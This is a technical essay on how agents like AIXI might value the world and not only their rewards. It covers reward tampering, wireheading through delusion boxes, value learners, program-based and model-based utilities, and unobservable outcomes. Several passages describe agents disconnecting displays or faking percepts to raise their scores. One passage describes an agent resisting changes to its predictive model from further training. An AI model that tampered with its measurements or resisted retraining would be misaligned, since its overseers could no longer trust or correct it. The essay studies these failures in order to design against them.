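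A wrong model of the display can lead the doctor to tamper with it. Suppose the doctor with the 0.9 prior knows that a disconnected display will read "well", but its updating rule treats this reading as if the display were still connected. After disconnecting it, the doctor would be 98% sure that the patient is well and would value leaving the patient alone at 0.98. It values looking at only 0.90, so it disconnects the display to become more confident. This mismatch between prediction and updating could not occur if the doctor calculated the value of each policy directly from the products w(ν) × ν(h) × u(ν, h), because the same ν(h) would both predict the reading and weight the outcome.

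*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a related failure in agents whose reward function takes the agent's internal belief state as input. One predictive model might encode 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). If the first model is replaced by the second and the reward function stays the same, the agent will pursue the opposite goal, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its predictive model, even those from further training.

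### Learning the utility function instead

Wyeth's list refers to an earlier proposal for agents with goals beyond reward, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argues that an agent built to maximise expected reward will often work at cross-purposes to people, because maximising reward is not a human goal. One alternative is to replace the reward signal with a utility function over histories, which the designers have to specify completely in advance. Dewey calls an agent with such a function an observation-utility maximiser.

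Dewey's further step is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. In a passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes, the agent receives "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over them that depends on the history. After history h, a function U from the pool has probability P(U | h). Dewey calls such agents value learners. A value learner rates a complete history at

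Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summing over all U in the pool

and picks the action with the highest expected rating.

*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The pool contains two utility functions, one that rewards delivery to the home and one that rewards delivery to the workplace. Suppose each has probability 1/2 and finding out where the customer is reduces utility by 0.1. The value learner judges each future by the probabilities it would have in that future, so enquiring first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the drone enquires. If it used its current probabilities instead, delivery to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever it found out, so enquiring first would be worth only 0.4 and the drone would guess.

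But the value learner's rating of a history depends only on the history. As the same post points out, an agent that changes its utility function based on the history still has, overall, a single utility function of the history. The pool helps designers construct a utility function over histories, but it does not give them any other kind of utility function.

Dewey's value learners can learn any utility function, provided someone specifies P(U | h), which determines how the history h counts as evidence about the utility function U. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning (2016)* uses rewards as the evidence. For instance, a chess agent that doesn't know at first which board positions have high utility can infer this from the rewards it receives. But because of a delusion, the reward the agent observes may differ from the one the referee gave. To judge what a reward is evidence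 of, the agent still needs beliefs about how its environment produces rewards.

Wyeth comments that Dewey's proposal mostly postpones the problem, and that giving the utility function the true environment seems a better first step. The two ideas are related. In the doctor example, if the pool contains one function that rewards treating and one that rewards leaving the patient alone, and their probabilities equal the posterior probabilities that the patient is ill or well, the value learner's ratings are exactly the numbers in the table. Any environment utility yields a value learner in this way, with one function U(h) = u(ν, h) for each candidate environment ν and with P(U | h) set to w(ν | h). Bayes' rule then determines what counts as evidence, so the designers do not have to specify it separately.

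Dewey's scheme also permits other answers, including bad ones. Suppose the designers specify that after any "well" reading, whether or not the display is connected, the utility function that rewards leaving the patient alone has probability 0.95, and that after an "ill" reading the one that rewards treatment still has probability 8/9. With even odds on the patient's health, looking is worth 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 8/9 ≈ 0.92 and disconnecting is worth 0.95. The value learner therefore disconnects the display, which makes the easier utility function more probable. *Value learners & wireheading* notes that an agent cannot deliberately do this if the probabilities are well behaved. Bayesian posteriors are, because their expected value always equals the prior. If the doctor looks, the probability that the patient is well will be 9/11 with probability 0.55 and 1/9 with probability 0.45, which averages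 to the prior of 1/2.

### Equal choices and equal content

The rewriting argument proves that, under a fixed prior, an environment utility and its induced history utility lead to the same choices. Either is enough to predict what a finished agent will do. But the translation changes other quantities, and Kosoy identifies Bayesian regret as an important one. Bayesian regret is the difference between the utility the agent expects and the utility it could expect if it knew the true environment from the start.

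With even odds, the doctor expects 0.85. A doctor who knew the patient's condition would always decide correctly and get 1, so the regret is 0.15. If we score both doctors with the table instead, the regret falls to zero, as if knowing the patient's condition had no value beyond the display's reading. When the patient is ill but the display reads "well", the table still assigns 0.82 to leaving the patient alone and 0.18 to treating. To maximise its score, the informed doctor does not treat a patient it knows to be ill. Its expected score is about 0.87 with an ill patient and 0.83 with a well one. The average is 0.85, the same as the uninformed doctor's.

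If an agent's prior is unknown, its choices also don't determine what it values. Suppose a second doctor starts with a probability of 0.9 that the patient is well, and assigns a utility of 5 to treating an ill patient and 5/9 to leaving a well one alone. Prior times utility is 0.1 × 5 = 1/2 for the first and 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2 for the second, the same products as for the first doctor. The two doctors therefore assign the same expected value to every policy and always act alike, although the second considers treating an ill patient nine times as important as leaving a well one alone. Their choices differ if both adopt a prior of 1/2. After a "well" reading, the first doctor still leaves the patient alone. For the second, treating is now worth 2/11 × 5 ≈ 0.91 and leaving the patient alone 9/11 × 5/9 ≈ 0.45, so it treats every patient, whatever the display reads.

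## Three ways to give the utility function access to the world

To represent a doctor's concern for the patient separately from the doctor's beliefs, designers have to decide what the utility function takes as input. Wyeth suggests the true environment together with the history. In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed using the program that runs the world, and Hibbard proposed using the internal states of the agent's learned model of the environment.

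### The environment and the history

Wyeth's environment utility u(μ, h) depends on the true environment μ and the history h. The agent does not know μ, so it maximises the sum of w(ν) × ν(h) × u(ν, h) over all candidate environments ν and histories h, where w(ν) is the weight it gives to ν and ν(h) is the probability of h under ν. The utility of the actual outcome is u(μ, h), which the agent may never learn.

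An environment includes the percepts that would have followed other actions, so u can depend on facts that the history does not show. Suppose the agent from the parcel example keeps both parcels. The history is then kGkG whether the post works (ν₁) or not (ν₂). An agent that wants the distant town to have a working post can still assign this history utility 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂. But u cannot depend on anything in the environment that neither affects the percept probabilities nor appears in the history.

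### The program and the actions

Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* responds to an earlier proposal, Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, which replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over the agent's history. Mennen objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a function's penalties for tampering.

The alternative starts from the observation that the program running the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. The utility function should therefore have the form U(q, a). At first it is not clear where to put such a function, because the usual formula for AIXI does not mention individual programs. With a lifetime of m steps, AIXI chooses its action at step k by maximising

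Σ max Σ … max Σ [r(eₖ) + … + r(eₘ)] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where the sums run over the percepts from step k onwards and the maxima over the actions after step k. The formula omits the division by the probability of past percepts, which does not affect the choice.

Mennen now uses the form of ξ that sums over programs. With ℓ(q) for the length of q in bits, it is

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summing over all programs q that print e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

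The reward sum is the same for all the programs in this group, because they all print the same percepts. We can therefore move it inside the sum, and the innermost part of the formula becomes

Σ [r(eₖ) + … + r(eₘ)] × 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each term now refers to one program and one sequence of actions, so we can replace the rewards with the new utility function:

Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rest of the formula stays as it was. For a fixed policy π, the expected value is simply

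V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × U(q, a), summing over all programs q

where a is the sequence of actions that results when π interacts with q. The history does not appear as an argument because q is deterministic and anyone can recover the percepts by running it on a. Mennen assumes that U is bounded, since otherwise the sum might not converge.

For an example, give the agent one parcel and three actions. It can send the parcel (s), keep it (k), or let it go to waste while a delusion box prints a letter of thanks (b). There are two programs, both unrealistically short. In q₁, which has 3 bits, the friend receives the parcel and writes back. In q₂, which has 4 bits, a postal clerk steals it and forges the letter. Both programs print L after s or b, and G after k. Let U be 1 if the friend gets the parcel, 1/2 if the agent has the use of the goods, and 0 otherwise. The totals are

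- send: 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.125
- keep: (1/8 + 1/16) × 1/2 ≈ 0.094
- box: 0

The agent sends the parcel. An agent rewarded with 1 for every letter would be indifferent between sending the parcel and using the box.

Seven years earlier, *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) described a similar agent. Its utility is a function of a chosen variable in the environment, and it averages this utility over the variable's possible values, given the complete history. One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent perceives one region of the grid and controls another. Its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the whole grid, even though it may not see most of the gliders it creates.

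### The states of a learned model

Mennen's agent considers every program that could be running the world. Hibbard's agent settles on the single probabilistic program that best explains its history. If P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the percepts in h in response to the actions in h, this model q₀ is the program with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

The utility of a history is then the average of u(h, z) over the internal states z that the model may have gone through:

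u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z), summing over all sequences z of internal states

Planners had long used this kind of average for worlds whose rules are known in advance. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, gives the example of a person facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. For a small fee the person can listen, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The best strategy they found is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, which makes the person about 97% sure. Accurate information is worth paying for because the payoff depends on where the tiger really is.

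Hibbard's agent has to learn the rules first, so the designers do not know what the learned model will look like. They can only describe the things they care about and rely on an algorithm to find the matching parts of the model.

Choosing a single model also discards information. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to give a patient a drug, and two models remain. In the first, which has probability 0.55, the drug raises the patient's utility from 0.5 to 0.6. In the second, which has probability 0.45, the drug kills the patient, giving a utility of 0. An agent that relies on the more probable model gives the drug. An agent that averages over both models expects a utility of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 with the drug and 0.5 without it, so it withholds the drug.

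| Form | What the utility can depend on | What it cannot depend on |
|---|---|---|
| u(μ, h) | The history, and the percept probabilities after any actions | Hidden events that leave both unchanged |
| U(q, a) | Everything the program computes in response to the actions | Anything the program does not compute |
| u(h, z) | The history, and the internal states of the most probable model | Anything that model omits |

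### An agent that leaves its observations alone

Hibbard's first example is a small world with a delusion box, in which one can work out what the agent will do. The world has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At each step they change as follows:

- sₜ is true if exactly one of rₜ₋₁ and vₜ₋₁ is true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, the result is reversed.
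- rₜ = sₜ₋₁
- vₜ = rₜ₋₁

Without the reversals, the variables would either stay false forever or go through a fixed cycle of seven combinations.

The agent receives two observations, o and p, and each of its actions has four parts, a, b, c and d. If b is false, o shows s and p shows v. If b is true, the delusion box makes o show c and p show d, so the agent sees whatever it has chosen to see. Part a is a guess that has no effect on the world. The utility at each step is 1 if a matches "the environment variable that is not observed" in o or p, and 0 otherwise.

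The agent first learns how the world works over a long training period. The observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so something else must track the position in the cycle. If the agent uses the box for a while and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without the interruption, so the position must be stored outside the observations. Hibbard concludes that the agent needs at least three hidden variables to explain this. A computer search through 1,458 possible rules of the simplest suitable kind finds only the true rule, which appears twice because its two inputs can go in either order. The agent is therefore very likely to learn the correct model, though Hibbard argues for this step rather than proving it. Once the agent has the model, the description of the unobserved variable identifies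 r.

The expected utility of a guess is the probability the agent assigns to it:

u(h) = P(r is true | h) if a is true, and P(r is false | h) if a is false

If the agent has no idea about r, both guesses are worth 0.5. To do better, it needs an accurate estimate of r, which requires real observations. The agent can predict that using the box would make its later estimates less accurate and so lower its utility. Hibbard concludes that the agent will keep b false.

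Using the box would also make the agent's guesses less accurate. With the box off, the agent always guesses correctly, because r is a copy of the previous s, which it has just observed. If it turns the box on for one step, it must predict s for its next guess, which is right with probability 0.99. If it leaves the box on, the reversals it has missed accumulate, and its guesses eventually become no better than chance. After 70 steps, for example, a reversal at any of 40 of them would have inverted the value it needs. The guess is right if an even number of reversals happened at those 40 steps, which has probability (1 + 0.98⁴⁰)/2 ≈ 0.72.

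In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches it predicts correctly three times out of four and guesses the fourth time, for an average utility of 0.875. If the box is always on, the average falls to 0.5. The utility depends on the variable in the world. If it depended on the observation, the agent could use the box to show itself whatever it had predicted and get 1 every time.

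Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. No known algorithm finds the most probable program, so real agents would have to use approximations. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. In the first example, setting the chance of a reversal to zero would let the agent predict r forever, and using the box would not lower its utility. Its beliefs about r would still be correct, but it would have no reason to keep checking whether its model had missed something.

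The examples also favour observation in a way that Hibbard does not discuss. Both utilities reward correct guesses about a variable that the agent cannot change. If the first agent's utility were instead 1 whenever r is true, the agent would be indifferent to the box, because nothing it does, including observing r, affects whether r is true. Hibbard's general explanation, that an agent with a model-based utility has to improve its estimates, applies only if better estimates lead to better choices.

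### What is left of wireheading

Wireheading gets its name from experiments in which rats neglected food to press a bar that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains. An artificial agent wireheads when it gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Mennen writes that with U(q, a) "there is no danger of the agent wireheading".

This is correct for false percepts. In the parcel example, the box prints the same letter that the friend would write, but U is computed from what happens in the program, where the friend gets nothing. However, U has to identify what happens correctly in every program. Suppose the designers want the friend to be healthy, and write a U that finds the friend's hospital file in the program and returns 1 if the file reads "healthy". The agent could then maximize U by paying someone to change the file. All its percepts would be accurate, and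 it would know that the friend was ill. The hospital file would have the same role as the doctor's display, but would be further away from the agent.

A similar problem affects utilities based on a learned model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Hibbard's approach works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to produce beliefs that the function misinterprets. The paper adds that training a model only to predict observations does not encourage it to represent progress on a task unless some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

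An agent with a perfect U can still be wrong about the world. One commenter on Heinisch's post asks how a machine with only sensory data can tell real from apparent utility. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that a model-based utility requires an accurate model, citing the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard regards such mistakes as much simpler failures than wireheading.

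No experience could correct some of these mistakes. Hay points out that an agent can test its predictions of percepts at every step and learn from its errors, but in general cannot test its conclusions about a hidden variable. In the parcel example, q₁ and q₂ print the same percepts whatever the agent does, so q₁ will always be exactly twice as probable as q₂. On a different reference machine, q₁ might be 4 bits long and q₂ 3 bits. Sending would then be worth 1/16 ≈ 0.063, less than the 0.094 for keeping, and the agent would always keep such parcels, even with a kind utility function.

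A badly chosen universal prior can also cause lasting problems for ordinary AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI may then never come to act optimally, and that extra exploration can alleviate this. But exploration helps only where different programs output different percepts, so it would not help the agent decide between q₁ and q₂.

An agent might also try to replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it will not do so if the discount factor is constant, the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The agent judges any replacement by its current utility function, under which no replacement can do better than continuing to choose the best actions. The proof also applies to history utilities, so this is not a special advantage of model-based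 ones.

### When a best policy exists

An agent with a finite lifetime has only finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them is as good as any other. With an infinite lifetime, there may be no best policy. In Mennen's example, the agent has two actions, which we can call waiting and stopping. If it first stops at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it waits forever, its utility is 0. Whatever step the agent chooses, stopping one step later would give it higher utility. For example, it gets 0.9 by stopping at step 10 and 0.99 by stopping at step 100.

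The natural rule for an infinite lifetime does badly here. The agent takes the action with the highest supremum, where an action's supremum is the smallest number that no value of a policy beginning with that action exceeds. Waiting always has a supremum of 1, because the agent can still stop arbitrarily late, whereas stopping now is worth only 1 − 1/n. The agent therefore waits forever and gets 0.

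This happens because the utility function jumps. The later a plan stops ("stop at step 10", "stop at step 100" and so on), the longer it matches the plan of waiting forever and the closer its utility gets to 1, but waiting forever has utility 0. Mennen's continuity condition rules out such jumps by requiring that, for each program q, if a series of action sequences matches the sequence a for more and more initial steps, their utilities approach U(q, a). In effect, actions in the very distant future must make very little difference to utility.

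Mennen proves that if U is bounded and meets this condition, an agent that follows the rule achieves the supremum over all policies. The proof has two parts:

1. There is a series of policies that agree with the agent's own policy on more and more histories, and whose values approach the supremum. The agent always takes an action from which it is still possible to come as close to the supremum as one likes. We can therefore fix its responses to any finite number of histories and choose the remaining responses to make the shortfall as small as we want.
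2. If a series of policies approaches a policy in this way, their values approach its value. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and choose any small number ε. Far enough along the series, the utilities are within ε/2 of their limits for all programs except a group with a total weight below ε/2. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the two groups together change the value by less than ε.

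Applied to the series from the first part, the second part shows that the value of the agent's own policy equals the supremum.

If the condition fails, Mennen suggests choosing a small ε at the start, picking any policy whose value is within ε of the supremum, and following it forever. For ε = 0.01, the agent in the example could plan to stop at step 101.

A shorter proof that a best policy exists uses the fact that the set of policies is compact, so every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, uses this argument for discounted rewards, where two policies count as close if they first differ at a late step. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for every continuous history utility.

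Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the more general theorem that any upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its supremum. Such a function can jump up at a limit but not down. If waiting forever were worth 2 instead of 0, the utility in Mennen's example would still jump, but waiting forever would be the best policy.

The compactness argument extends to environment utilities. Suppose u(ν, h) is bounded and, for each candidate ν, continuous in the history. Then the expected value within each candidate is a continuous function of the policy. The overall value is a weighted sum of these functions, and it is also continuous because the utilities are bounded and the weights add up to at most 1. A best policy therefore exists. The argument requires continuity only within each candidate, which is weaker than continuity of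 the induced history utility.

### A bet on a coin's hidden bias

The following example is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. At step 1, an agent bets on whether a coin favours heads or tails. It then watches the coin being flipped forever and cannot affect how it lands. The coin lands heads with probability 2/3 in one candidate environment, which has weight 0.6, and with probability 1/3 in the other, which has weight 0.4. The environment utility is 1 if the bet matches the bias and 0 otherwise.

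Within each candidate, the utility depends only on the first action, so it is continuous in the history. A best policy exists, namely betting on heads, which has an expected utility of 0.6.

The induced history utility of a bet on heads is the posterior probability that the coin favours heads. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them. After 15 heads and 5 tails, the odds are 0.6/0.4 × 2¹⁰ = 1,536 to 1, so the probability is over 0.999. In a complete, infinite history, the proportion of heads converges to 2/3 or 1/3 with probability 1, and the posterior probability converges to 1 or 0 respectively.

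The induced utility is discontinuous. Continuity would require two complete histories to have nearly equal utilities if they share a long enough beginning. But after any finite beginning, including one with 15 heads and 5 tails, the proportion of heads may still settle at either 2/3 or 1/3, so histories with utility 1 and histories with utility 0 share beginnings of any length. Choosing different values for histories with probability zero would not make the utility continuous, because after every beginning one candidate gives probability 1 to continuations in which the proportion settles at 2/3, and the other gives probability 1 to those in which it settles at 1/3.

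Adding the rest of AIXI's candidates, each with utility 0, does not help either. The posterior weight of the heads-favouring candidate still goes to zero on almost every sequence generated by the tails-favouring candidate, and to a positive number on almost every sequence generated by the heads-favouring candidate.

Wyeth and Hutter's existence result requires a continuous history utility, so it does not cover this bet. A best policy still exists, because each policy's expected value is the same under the induced utility as under the original one.

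Mennen's theorem covers a version of the bet. Each program in that setting is deterministic and prints one sequence of heads and tails. We can set U to 0 if the sequence depends on the agent's actions. Otherwise, U is 1 if the long-run proportion of heads matches the bet and 0 if it does not. For any fixed program, U then depends only on the first action, so it is continuous, although the same outcome written as a function of the history is not continuous.

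## What the environment argument leaves out

Wyeth doubts that u(μ, h) can represent everything people care about, because random events inside μ may affect other conscious beings without the agent ever observing those events directly.

This doubt combines two difficulties. First, μ only gives the probabilities of percepts, so it doesn't include a being that never affects any percept. Second, even someone who knew the whole program running the world might not know how its hidden coin tosses came out.

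### Two programs with the same output

Consider two programs that print the percept 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. The empty program does nothing else. The inhabited program also simulates a suffering being on a work tape that the agent cannot read. Both give the percept 0 probability 1 after every history, so they are the same environment μ, and u(μ, h) is the same whichever program is running. A program utility U(q, a), however, can be 0 for the empty program and −1 for the inhabited one.

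Every environment utility is extensional, meaning it depends only on an environment's input-output behaviour and not on the program that produces it. Heinisch restated the proposal in terms of semimeasures and thought the two versions were more or less equivalent. Mennen objected that a program also determines the machine's state at every step, so an agent can care whether the machine is printing 0s on a part of the tape that the agent cannot see.

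For prediction, Heinisch is right that the choice hardly matters, but a utility function can depend on more than percepts.

AIXI's candidates come from a numbered list, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define K(ν) as the complexity of ν's number on the list. If μ stood for this number, an environment utility could use it to look up the program behind it. But different programs can produce the same environment, and a function that gives them different values is a program utility.

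Extensional utilities can still depend on many events the agent never perceives, because μ includes the percepts that would follow actions the agent never takes. If opening a hatch would reveal the suffering being, u could distinguish the two programs even if the agent never opened it. Alice, who donates to a malaria charity, could in principle travel to Africa and see how people there are doing, so an extensional utility can represent her concern for them, though not concern for beings that no course of action would reveal.

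Such a being could be an ordinary person. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines locking someone in a black box that tortures them for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. The commenter knows about the torture and considers it bad, although nobody can ever observe it. If nobody can open the box, a program that computes the 50 years of torture outputs the same percepts as one that deletes the person when the lid closes.

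### Chance events that leave no trace

Suppose the utility function takes the program as an argument, and the program reads coin flips as it runs. One hidden flip decides whether a distant town has a good harvest, and no news of the town ever reaches the agent, so the program and the history together do not determine whether the harvest is good.

An agent that maximises expected utility can average over the possibilities. Let c stand for the results of the hidden flips and v(q, h, c) for the utility of the complete outcome. Then define

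u(q, h) = Σ P(c | q, h) × v(q, h, c), summing over all possible results c

Every policy has the same expected value under u as under v, because the two calculations add up the same terms in different groups. This regrouping turned an environment utility into an induced history utility, and Hibbard uses it when averaging over a model's internal states.

Another solution is to write the results of the flips into the program. A 10-bit program that reads one hidden flip becomes two deterministic 11-bit programs, one for each result. Their weights add up to the original weight, since 2^(−11) + 2^(−11) = 2^(−10). Mennen's U(q, a) treats chance this way, so its argument includes the results of the flips.

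The order of the steps matters if utility is not a linear function of welfare. Suppose the town's total welfare is 0 or 100, depending on the flip, and the designers use the square root of welfare so that each additional unit counts for less. Taking the square root of each outcome and then averaging gives

1/2 × √0 + 1/2 × √100 = 5

Averaging first and then taking the square root gives √50 ≈ 7.07. Suppose the agent could instead guarantee the town a welfare of 36, which has a square root of 6. It would prefer the flip if it averages first, but the guarantee if it takes square roots first.

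If the square root measures how good each outcome is, expected utility theory requires the first method. The designers then need to know the possible levels of welfare and their probabilities, because an average of 50 could also come from a town whose welfare is certain to be 50. But economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's chances also matter in themselves.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from principles of rational choice under uncertainty. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the argument leaves no room for fair chances. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the objection with two patients who have an equal claim to a single kidney.

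| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
| No lottery | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

It is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, so the two options have equally good results however the coin lands. Arguments like Harsanyi's need a principle called State Dominance, which implies that the options are equally good overall. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives both patients a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a theory is incompatible with Diamond's view if it first values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines these values.

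Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, modify Harsanyi's axioms to allow for a concern for fair chances. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging by results. His criterion converts each result into the equal distribution of welfare that would be just as good before averaging. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that one can accept both ways of judging under risk, where the probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty.

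The form of the utility function affects how an agent can represent a preference for the lottery. If the function does not take the program's coin flips as input, u(q, h) can be higher for a program that holds a fair lottery, because the patients' chances are a property of the program. Mennen's form splits the lottery into two deterministic programs, one for each recipient. U can then favour them only if it depends on whether a coin flip inside each program decided who got the kidney. This resembles the philosopher John Broome's reply to Diamond, that if a lottery is fairer, the fairness belongs in the description of each outcome.

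### One mixture, many sets of components

An agent that takes the square root of expected welfare also treats a hidden flip differently from its own uncertainty. If it considers two programs equally likely, one in which the town's welfare is 0 and one in which it is 100, its expected utility is 5. If it is certain of a single program in which a hidden flip decides between 0 and 100, its expected utility is about 7.07. In both cases, it expects the same percepts and considers welfare of 0 and 100 equally likely.

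The mixture ξ does not determine which description is right, because different terms can add up to the same sum. Suppose an agent will see a single coin toss and wants the coin to be fair. It might be certain that the coin is fair, or it might think the coin has either two heads or two tails, with probability 1/2 each. Either way, it predicts heads with probability 1/2. But if its utility is 1 for a fair coin and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

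Likewise, for universal mixtures, the sum over programs and the sum over environments agree up to a constant factor. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove the stronger result that, for sequences without actions, the two methods produce exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value for the empty sequence.

The proof in one direction is short. Every program that produces output on the universal machine consists of a code for some machine T, followed by an input for T. If we group the programs by this code, the probabilities of the inputs in each group add up to the semimeasure that T produces from random bits, and a code of n bits gives its group a weight of 2^(−n). Grouping therefore turns a sum over deterministic programs into a sum over noisy environments without changing the prior.

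There is even more freedom, because ξ is one of its own components. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, notes that this is not true of most classes of environments. Leike and Hutter use the fact that mixing ξ with any candidate produces another universal mixture. If that candidate is ξ itself, the result is ξ again. We can therefore reduce every original weight to a tenth, give the remaining nine tenths to ξ as a single candidate, and leave every prediction unchanged:

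0.1 × Σ w(ν) × ν(h) + 0.9 × ξ(h) = ξ(h)

But the expected utility now depends mostly on u(ξ, h), the utility of the history h in an environment that blends all the others. Every policy's expected utility stays the same if u(ξ, h) equals the induced history utility ū(h), the average of u over the original candidates after h. More generally, how we divide up a mixture doesn't affect expected utility if the utility of any blend is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities given the history. This condition holds when utility is expected welfare, but not when it is the square root of expected welfare.

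A program utility avoids the problem by using only individual deterministic programs as components. But the agent then needs to know which program is running, and it may not be able to determine this from its percepts.

### Odds that never change

Suppose the empty program is 100 bits long and the inhabited one is 110 bits long. Their prior weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−110), so the odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of the empty program. As with the friend's letter and the clerk's forgery, the two programs always produce the same percepts, so these odds never change. If there are no other candidates, the agent assigns a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%, to the suffering being's existence.

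The agent could also have a button that lowers its utility by 1 but relieves the being's suffering, if there is a being. The percept is still 0 whether or not the agent presses it. If the relief is worth S, pressing has a positive expected value only if S/1,025 > 1, or S > 1,025. On a different reference machine, the inhabited program might be 100 bits long and the empty one 110. The agent would then press the button whenever S was greater than about 1.001. Its utility function and evidence are the same in both cases, so its willingness to help the hidden being depends on which machine its designers chose.

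The choice of machine matters much less for predicting percepts. Hutter restates a theorem by Ray Solomonoff for sequences that the agent does not influence. The expected sum of squared prediction errors, over infinitely many steps, is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, that is about 69 plus the constant. Changing the machine changes K(μ) by a limited amount, so the errors still approach zero. There is no similar theorem for utilities that depend on hidden events, because no percept reveals an error about them.

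Hutter also notes that the posterior may never single out the true hypothesis if others are indistinguishable from it, but that predictions and decisions can still be good. This is reassuring if utility depends only on percepts, but the decision about the button depends on which of two indistinguishable programs is running.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can permanently mislead even an ordinary reward-seeking AIXI. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a large weight to an environment that imitates ξ as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, its percepts provide no evidence against this environment. With initial weights of 1/2 for the environment and ε/2 for ξ, the environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε), which is about 91% for ε = 0.1. The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects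 the policy to yield an average reward above ε. Unlike the agent with the button, this one could test its belief by deviating, but it considers the risk too great.

Permanent odds can also favour the existence of hidden beings. Yudkowsky points out that a universal prior penalises a program for the length of its code, not for the memory it uses. A billion extra galaxies add almost nothing to the code if they obey the same equations as the first one. Suppose a spaceship leaves for a supercluster so distant that the expansion of the universe will stop the colonists from ever sending a message back. A program in which the colonists vanish when they can no longer contact us needs an extra rule. If this rule takes 10 bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that they continue to exist.

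Yudkowsky calls such things the "implied invisible", because their existence follows from laws that we have already tested. The "additional invisible", such as the being in the inhabited program, needs a separate assumption. The extra particles in a large world do make a model more complex, however, if the model has to specify the exact position of every particle to predict as well as it does.

A comment on the proposal to define utility over every computable environment challenges the assumption that the candidates include the true environment. The commenter accepts that the proposal works for a literal AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and a computable world. But a real agent's world is at least as complex as the agent, so none of its candidates would simulate the world's true state. They would be approximations, kept because they predicted percepts well, and there is no reason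 to expect them to get utilities right. For example, the best predictor of the agent's camera images might contain no model of the distant friend.

This objection goes further than the 1,024-to-1 example, in which the true program keeps some weight. One reply is to assume that candidates with similar predictions have similar utilities. The commenter considers this assumption the part of the problem that still needs a solution.

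### Limiting utility to what an experiment could reveal

Kosoy makes a restriction of this kind precise. In a motivating example, an agent has two actions and always receives the same percept. One action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The starting state has reward 1/2. If the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects a reward of 1/2 at every step and can never improve on that. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, its expected total is 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

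Kosoy attributes the problem to a reward that depends on differences nobody could observe. Such a reward is like Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no effect on the world, rather than about people in Africa. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states", each of which specifies the probability of every future percept after every possible course of action. An instrumental state is the same kind of object as an environment, so Kosoy's reward function R(μ) is a deliberately extensional type of environment utility.

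R must also be continuous, so the environment's behaviour in the very distant future can have only a small effect on the reward. And it must be affine, meaning the reward of a blend of environments is the average of the rewards of its parts. Kosoy's reason is that no observation can distinguish a blend from a lottery over its parts, so a reward that differed between them would again depend on something unobservable.

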